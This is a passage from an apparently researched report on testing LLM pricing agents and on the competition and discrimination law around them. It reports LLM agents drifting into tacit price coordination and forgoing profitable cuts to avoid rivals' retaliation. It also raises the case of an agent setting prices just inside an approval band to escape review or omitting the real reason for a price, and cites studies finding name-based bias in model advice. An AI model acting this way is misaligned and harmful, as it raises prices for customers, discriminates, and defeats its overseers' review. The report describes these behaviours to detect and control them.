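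When customers can switch between almost all the products in a city, the firm can treat the city as one unit. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new way of setting fares. Since the company has few cities to compare, it can run a *switchback experiment*, switching each city between the old and new methods at random times. To test a pricing agent, the firm would apply the agent's overrides across the whole market in some periods and not at all in others, then compare the market's total profit between the two sets of periods.

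The effects of one period can carry over into the next. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) explains that after fares change, drivers' locations and unfinished trips still reflect the old prices. The paper provides a test for the minimum time such effects last. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) recommends discarding the data from just after each switch. It finds that if these data are kept, the error shrinks no faster than the cube root of the experiment's length grows, so halving the error requires an experiment at least eight times as long.

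Switching works badly when customers take a long time to decide. Holtz and colleagues note that Airbnb guests often visit the site several times over days or weeks before booking. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) warns that slow effects can require at least a week between switches, which extends the test to weeks or months while the market changes.

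Customers may also wait for the cheaper period. Wu, Johari and colleagues (2024) prove in *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* that a test with two prices can't separate this waiting from ordinary price sensitivity, however long it runs. Suppose a small discount appears on a random half of days, and a purchase tomorrow is worth half as much to customers as the same purchase today. Their formula implies that a shop that can't tell who waited will overestimate price sensitivity by a factor of three. The shop would then cut its $120 price, even though that is already the best price. Adding a third price level removes the bias in their model, but it can make the estimate noisier, so it isn't always worth doing.

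For most shops, randomizing by cluster is probably the better starting point. Switching by period suits services that people buy for immediate use, such as rides.

### Checking that the agent is steady

A live test measures the average result of one version of the agent. That average predicts future results poorly if small changes in the prompt or the model alter the price. The firm can check for this with perhaps 50 past cases, running each version of each case 20 times.

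| Change to the case | Expected result |
|---|---|
| None | Prices stay within a few dollars of each other |
| Same facts in different words or a different order | The average price stays the same |
| An irrelevant number, such as "stored on shelf 160" | The average price stays the same |
| A new model version or setting | Any change in price has a good explanation |
| The stock-out removed | The price returns to the anchor |

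Like the T-shirt experiment described earlier, each test changes only one thing. If repeated prices for a case have a standard deviation of $5, chance will rarely move the average of 20 runs by more than about $3. If adding a shelf number shifts the average by more than that, the agent has a fault. The last test is necessary because an agent that always answers $120 would pass the others.

A newer model isn't necessarily better at pricing. In the simulated market that Ahmed and colleagues built, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $2,769 on average, while its successor, Opus 4.7, earned $1,001 at the same setting. GPT-5.4 earned $1,936 with high reasoning effort and $266 with none. A firm that changes the model or its settings should therefore treat the result as a new agent and repeat both the replay and the run beside the live system.

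### Rules for changing the agent's discretion

The value of overrides can differ greatly between types of event, so the firm should decide how much discretion to allow for each type separately. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, for example, merchants beat the tool only on growing products. A retailer that judged them by their average result would have ended overrides on those products too.

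These example rules could apply to stock-outs. The 95% range is the usual statistical margin around the measured override value.

| Result | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| The planned test is complete and the whole 95% range is above zero | Widen the approval band from 10% to 15% |
| The range includes zero | Keep the band and plan a second test |
| The whole range is below zero | Withdraw discretion, so that every override needs approval |
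| More than 5% of sampled overrides rest on a false or expired fact | Narrow the band to 5% at once |
| The model, prompt or search tool changes | Repeat the earlier stages, then restart live use with a 5% band |

With 565 cases in each group, a measured gain of $100 has a range of about $30 to $170, which justifies widening the band. A gain of $50 isn't enough, because its range of about −$20 to $120 includes zero.

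The firm has to agree on these rules before it sees any results. If a manager checks ten times during the test and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 19%. Testing many event types also produces false findings. If the firm tests 20 types and overrides have no effect in any of them, about one will still show a significant gain or loss by chance. Keeping the anchor for a few more weeks usually costs little, so a firm can reasonably require a second test before it widens the band and accept weaker evidence for narrowing it.

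A test of overrides up to $132 provides no evidence about overrides to $138, so the firm needs a new test before it widens the band. Even after that test, it should keep replacing perhaps one override in ten with the anchor price, because a good agent can start to perform badly when demand changes. In Ahmed and colleagues' simulation, the two models that improved fastest before customers' preferences changed were among the worst at adapting afterwards.

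Since these tests take months, the firm also needs warning signs that it can check every week. One is that nearly all the overrides move prices in the same direction. During stock-outs most overrides should be increases, so the firm has to compare overrides within one type of event. If the agent raises prices during stock-outs but never lowers them when a rival cuts its price, it may be biased toward high prices.

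Another sign is a cluster of prices just inside the band, such as dozens at $131 or $132. The agent may be choosing prices that avoid review, which is easier if its prompt states the band, so it is safer to leave the band out. The band may also be too tight. If the random returns show that overrides near the edge earn clearly more than the anchor, a wider band is worth testing.

Repeated reasons are a third sign. If the agent justifies 200 overrides with "strong demand and premium quality", it may be writing the same explanation regardless of the case. But one event, such as a port strike, can also affect 200 products. A reviewer can open a few of the sources to check whether the event affects those products.

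## Effects on competition and on customers, and what the law requires

The tests in the previous section measure an override by the profit it brings the firm. But a price can raise profit because it helps rivals avoid competing, or because some customers pay more for a reason the law forbids. A reviewer who checks only the facts and the likely profit would approve either price.

### When pricing agents stop competing

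Competition law mainly targets agreements between rivals. If two shops separately choose high prices, each expecting the other to do the same, they usually break no law in the United States or the European Union, even though their customers pay as much as if the shops had agreed.

LLM agents can reach this result without anyone telling them to. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated markets in which sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each unit cost 0.10 to supply, and customers would pay up to 0.36. Competition should push prices almost down to cost, because any seller can take all the customers by charging slightly less than the others. Most of the conventional learning algorithms in the study reached that level, although some needed millions of rounds.

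The LLM agents reached very different outcomes depending on how the researchers had set them up. Both set-ups below used Gemini 3 Flash with a prompt that stressed profit, and each agent competed against a copy of itself.

| | Ended near the monopoly price | Ended near the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| How often the LLM decides | Every round | Every 50 rounds |
| What it returns | One price | Probabilities for 21 possible prices |
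| What it reads | The full record of the last 100 rounds | A summary of its own results over 150 rounds |
| Rival's prices | Visible | Hidden |
| Customers' share of the gains from trade | 15% | 95% |

The gains from trade are 0.26, the difference between the cost and the most that customers would pay. The customers' shares of these gains therefore imply an average price of about 0.32 in the first set-up and 0.11 in the second.

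To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a second market, where the products were not identical. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half. Combining all the changes left 13% of the excess. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so these figures are rough.

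Hiding a rival's prices from an agent doesn't reliably prevent high prices. When an agent with the full record competed against one that read only summaries of its own results, the average price in the last 100 rounds was 0.26, still far above the competitive level. The first agent kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. When both could see each other's prices, the average was 0.356, almost the maximum. Adding sellers didn't reliably lower prices either. Prices averaged 0.26 with three full-record agents and settled at 0.36 with four. Each market was run only once.

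An LLM agent can also push prices up against a very simple rival. One rival in the study always raised its price a step after a sale and lowered it a step after no sale. The agent matched the rival's price from the third round. Each tie split the customers, so the rival counted every round as a sale and kept raising its price until both reached the maximum in round 21. But agents that read only summaries earned 71% to 72% of the profit against four conventional learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them, so a firm can gain from an LLM agent without higher prices.

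None of these markets had a statistical anchor or a reviewer, and a real shop sells many products to customers who don't all choose the lowest price. But the pricing agents in this report often read rivals' prices, and many keep notes. A firm could tell its agent the current fact it needs, such as "the rival is out of stock until Friday", without giving it the rival's full price history. Bichler and colleagues suggest that online marketplaces could restrict this information similarly, but warn that this wouldn't guarantee competitive prices.

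A reviewer can check the agents' notes for ideas such as avoiding a price war or restoring a high price. These appeared in 94% of the notes in the set-up with full records, compared with 34% in one of the summary set-ups. Agents sometimes rejected a price cut that would have been profitable immediately because the rival might respond with lower prices later. A reviewer can also ask whether the proposed price would still be the best one if the rival never reacted to it. A higher price during a rival's stock-out passes this test because the extra customers are there whatever the rival does next, while a price of $135 "to encourage the rival to follow" fails it. Passing the test doesn't make a price lawful.

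Notes can also leave out the real reason for a price, so the firm needs to look at how prices move over time. For example, a price may drop briefly to win customers and then return to the same high level. Bichler and colleagues recommend logging the model version, the prompt, everything the agent observed, its memory, its recommendation and any human override. The review record described earlier already includes some of this.

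### What happens when people can reject the algorithm's price

Human overrides can break up this kind of coordination, even when the people overriding aren't trying to help customers. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested this with 300 participants in two German laboratories. Pairs of participants sold an identical product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper seller and would pay up to 4. If both sellers charged 4, each earned 120 a round. A seller who charged 3 while the other charged 4 earned 180.

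One group set prices without an algorithm. A second could hand all pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game. A third could receive the same algorithm's recommendations and override them in any round. The algorithm, which was not an LLM, started at the monopoly price of 4. If the rival charged anything else, the algorithm switched to 1, and it returned to 4 only after both sellers had charged 1 in the same round. Two copies of it therefore always charged 4.

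Participants liked having the last word. On average, 82% took the algorithm when they could override it, compared with 53% when they had to give up control. The lower of the two sellers' prices averaged:

| | No algorithm | Full delegation | Recommendation with override |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First game | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Fifth and last game | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

Full delegation raised prices at first. Later, fewer people delegated, partly because rivals who kept control had undercut the algorithm. Some of these rivals repeatedly cut their price for one round and then charged 1 to bring the algorithm back to 4. Sellers who had delegated earned about 21 a round against this tactic and about 90 otherwise. The rivals using it would also have earned more by staying at 4, so Normann and colleagues think these rivals wanted to beat the other seller.

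Overrides kept prices low in the third group. When the algorithm recommended 4, participants followed it 50% to 79% of the time, depending on the game. If a seller charged less, the algorithm then recommended 1. Participants charged more than 1 in 32% to 43% of those cases, which delayed the return to 4. When both sellers in a pair received recommendations, they earned about 69 each per round, instead of the 120 they would have earned by following them.

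A firm that measured the value of overrides here would conclude that its staff were wasting money, even though their overrides lowered prices for customers. The result may not carry over to a busy pricing team that accepts nearly every price the model recommends. It is also weak evidence about overrides by an LLM, which may be much less likely than a person to try to beat the other seller.

The design of pricing software can also affect prices. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), participants used a dashboard to build simple pricing rules, which then competed for 50 rounds. The researchers added features found in commercial tools, such as warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies and advice from an LLM. Most of these additions raised market prices. Average prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat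 rule, and LLM advice didn't raise prices further. When LLMs built the rules, reasoning models reached much higher prices than people did, while models without reasoning ended with low prices. A firm should therefore check the messages its vendor's software shows reviewers. A warning that a price cut "may start a price war" encourages reviewers to think about the rival's reaction, which is the reasoning they should be questioning.

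### How a shared anchor aligns rivals

Rivals can also end up with similar prices because they buy their anchors from the same company. In the earlier example, two products cost nothing to make, and a firm charging *p* sells 200 − 2*p* + *q* units, where *q* is the rival's price. If each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, both charge about $67 and earn about $8,900.

Now suppose both firms have followed the same vendor's recommendations for years. Because their prices have always moved together, the vendor's model estimates demand incorrectly, as in the earlier example, and recommends $100 to both. At that price each earns $10,000, the most each could earn if the two set prices as a single company, even though they may never have spoken to each other.

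A manager who can reject the recommendation has a reason to do so. If the rival stays at $100, the manager's best response is to charge $75, which raises the firm's profit to $11,250 and cuts the rival's to $7,500. The rival then has a reason to cut its own price, and both prices move back toward $67. Pressure on managers to accept the recommendation removes this competition.

American authorities made a similar argument against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that competing landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through the software, including signed leases and renewal offers, and to use that data to align their rents, according to its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). The software allegedly used rivals' data to set a range for each rent, and its recommendations could go above the top of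 the range but not below the bottom. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords using RealPage set the rents of about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

### The RealPage settlement

RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. A judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. The terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) deal directly with the division of work between software and people:

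| Feature | What the terms require of RealPage |
|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | Each user must set the conditions, including the largest increase and decrease |
| Limits on daily changes | The same percentage up and down, chosen by the user |
| Price range | Users can let recommendations fall below the range as far as they rise above it |
| Overrides | The software can't prohibit, discourage or impede them, though users may record their reasons |
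| Incentives | No rewards to users for accepting prices, or to RealPage's staff for getting them to accept |
| Rivals' confidential data | Not used to produce a price, with narrow exceptions; training data must be at least 12 months old and not from current leases |

The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months.

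These terms bind only RealPage, but they show which features American authorities consider dangerous when rivals share a pricing system. The approval band for the $120 product would fit the terms, because it extends $12 either side of the anchor and the firm chose it. The terms would rule out a band that a vendor had preset for every client. Software that makes a price harder to change than to accept, like the hotel system described earlier, might count as impeding overrides.

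The ban on discouraging overrides applies to how a vendor treats its customers. It doesn't stop a retailer from limiting its own managers, as Zalando did when it blocked some of their discounts, because one firm's managers aren't competitors. Using a shared system can be illegal even if a firm is free to reject every recommendation, because the firm may have agreed with rivals to follow them, or shared confidential data with those rivals through the vendor.

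Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that several states told the court the federal deal doesn't end their own claims. In October 2026, a Tennessee judge gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements between renters and dozens of landlords that had used the software (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) said this was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

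### California's and New York's rules

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law bans using such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and it bans coercing someone into adopting its recommended price. It doesn't define coercion, so firms can't be sure how much pressure is too much. The law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to present facts at the outset that rule out independent decisions by the firms.

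The definition has no exception for public data. Two shops that use the same vendor's pricing agent could fall within it if the agent reads rivals' prices on the web. That alone isn't illegal, because a violation also requires an agreement or coercion. But a shop that buys such an agent should be able to show that it chose its own limits and often made its own decisions.

New York has two narrower laws. One, in effect since December 2025, bars landlords from setting rents with software that gathers data from several property owners and recommends what to charge. The other, in effect since November 2025, requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set the price. It has exceptions, including for insurers. If the agent sets the price of the $120 product based on a rival's stock-out, everyone sees the same price and the firm doesn't need to display the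 notice. If it offers one customer $110 after reading her purchase history, the firm probably does. The reviewer therefore needs to know whether a price is for everyone or for one person, and what data the agent had about that person.

### How context can carry race, sex, age or place into a price

An LLM agent often has information about a customer's race, sex or age that a statistical model may lack, because a message can contain a name, an address, a school or a mention of grandchildren. Even if the firm deletes the name, a postcode can indicate race where neighbourhoods are segregated.

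Groups of customers can also pay different prices on average even when the agent treats every message alike. Suppose it gives a $20 discount on the $120 product to anyone who asks, and 40% of men but only 20% of women ask. Men then pay $112 on average and women $116. No single conversation would look unfair to a reviewer, so someone has to compare the average prices for each group.

Whether such a gap is illegal depends on the product, the place and the cause. American federal law bans intentional racial discrimination in all kinds of contracts, and has stricter rules for credit and housing. Protection against price differences based on sex or age varies more between states. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral policies with unequal effects, but it didn't change state laws.

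Researchers test LLMs for bias by changing the name in a prompt and keeping everything else the same. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked several models, including GPT-4, for advice about named people in situations such as negotiating the purchase of a car. Across 42 versions of the prompts, the advice was systematically worse for names associated with racial minorities and women, and worst for names associated with Black women.

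Adding a relevant number to the prompt counteracted the disparities, while adding descriptive details had mixed effects and sometimes made them worse. Earlier sections treated a number's influence on the model mainly as a danger, but it may help here because it leaves the model less to infer from the name. An agent that starts from a statistical anchor may therefore treat customers more equally than one that invents a price. But the anchor must be fair, because if the shop charged some neighbourhoods more in the past and the statistical model learned from those prices, the agent will tend to repeat the difference.

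The later study *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger et al., 2025) sent 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT, asking for an opening salary offer. Changing the employee's gender changed the offers in all four versions, but by less than changing the university or the field of study. The largest gaps came from changing the model version, or from asking on behalf of the employer instead of the employee. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so a firm can't infer from the results how its own agent behaves, but they are a reason to add this test to the ones it repeats after changing the model or the prompt.

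A firm can run this test on its past cases. If repeated prices for the same case have a standard deviation of $5, the formula used earlier for live tests gives about 392 runs per group to find a $1 gap between two groups of names. The firm should use many names, because a single name can suggest age and social class as well as race. It should also compare final prices after discounts.

### What insurers and lenders already do

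Insurers and lenders have long had to control people who depart from a calculated price. In many American states, an insurer that covers businesses can adjust its formula's premium for things the formula misses, such as how well the customer maintains a building or trains its staff. Insurers call this schedule rating. The insurer files the permitted reasons and the maximum adjustment, often 25% up or down, with the state, and keeps evidence for each adjustment.

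A pricing agent could work under similar rules. The firm would list the facts that can justify an override, cap the total adjustment and require a document for each fact. The list would exclude race, sex, age and the customer's apparent willingness to pay. The drawback is that the agent could no longer act alone on an event the firm hadn't foreseen.

Lenders have to watch for patterns that can't be seen in any single loan file. A lender may make a *pricing exception*, a departure from its standard rate, when a borrower reports a better offer elsewhere. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American agency that supervises lenders, reported that some mortgage lenders had discriminated against Black and female borrowers in granting these exceptions. In 2013 Ally, a large American lender, agreed to pay $98 million over claims that dealers' mark-ups on car loans had been higher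 for Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The discretion that seems to have earned car dealers extra profit can therefore also lead to unlawful price differences.

When a customer tells a pricing agent that a rival now charges $100, the agent or reviewer should ask for the same proof it would ask of anyone else. The firm should also compare how often each group of customers gets the lower price. Suppose 12% of 1,000 customers in one group and 8% of 1,000 in another receive an exception. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in 1,000. The gap is a good reason to examine the files, but it doesn't prove discrimination, since one group may have had more rival offers. If the firm doesn't know which customers belong to which group, it can still test for unequal treatment by submitting the same request under different names.

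### European and British rules on oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Among pricing systems, these are mainly the ones that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Article 14 does not normally cover an agent that prices shoes or hotel rooms. Other EU law requires online sellers to tell consumers when they use automated decisions to personalise a price.

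Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the systems it covers to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article mentions automation bias, so a provider can't assume that adding an approval button is enough. The firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every premium.

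These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes insurance pricing. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

In 2026, four UK regulators, including the competition and data protection authorities, issued a joint statement on AI agents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that existing consumer and data protection laws apply to agents, and that organisations are no less responsible for the agents they use when those agents act autonomously. The statement mainly concerns agents that shop for consumers, but the same principle would make a shop responsible for an unlawful price quoted by its agent.

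The regulators followed it with a report on consumers and AI. Lewis Silkin writes that respondents wanted approval before an agent acts, spending limits, a clear way to switch the agent off and records of what it did. Consumers also expected that human oversight could change the outcome. A reviewer who sees that a price is unfair but has no authority to lower it would not meet that expectation.
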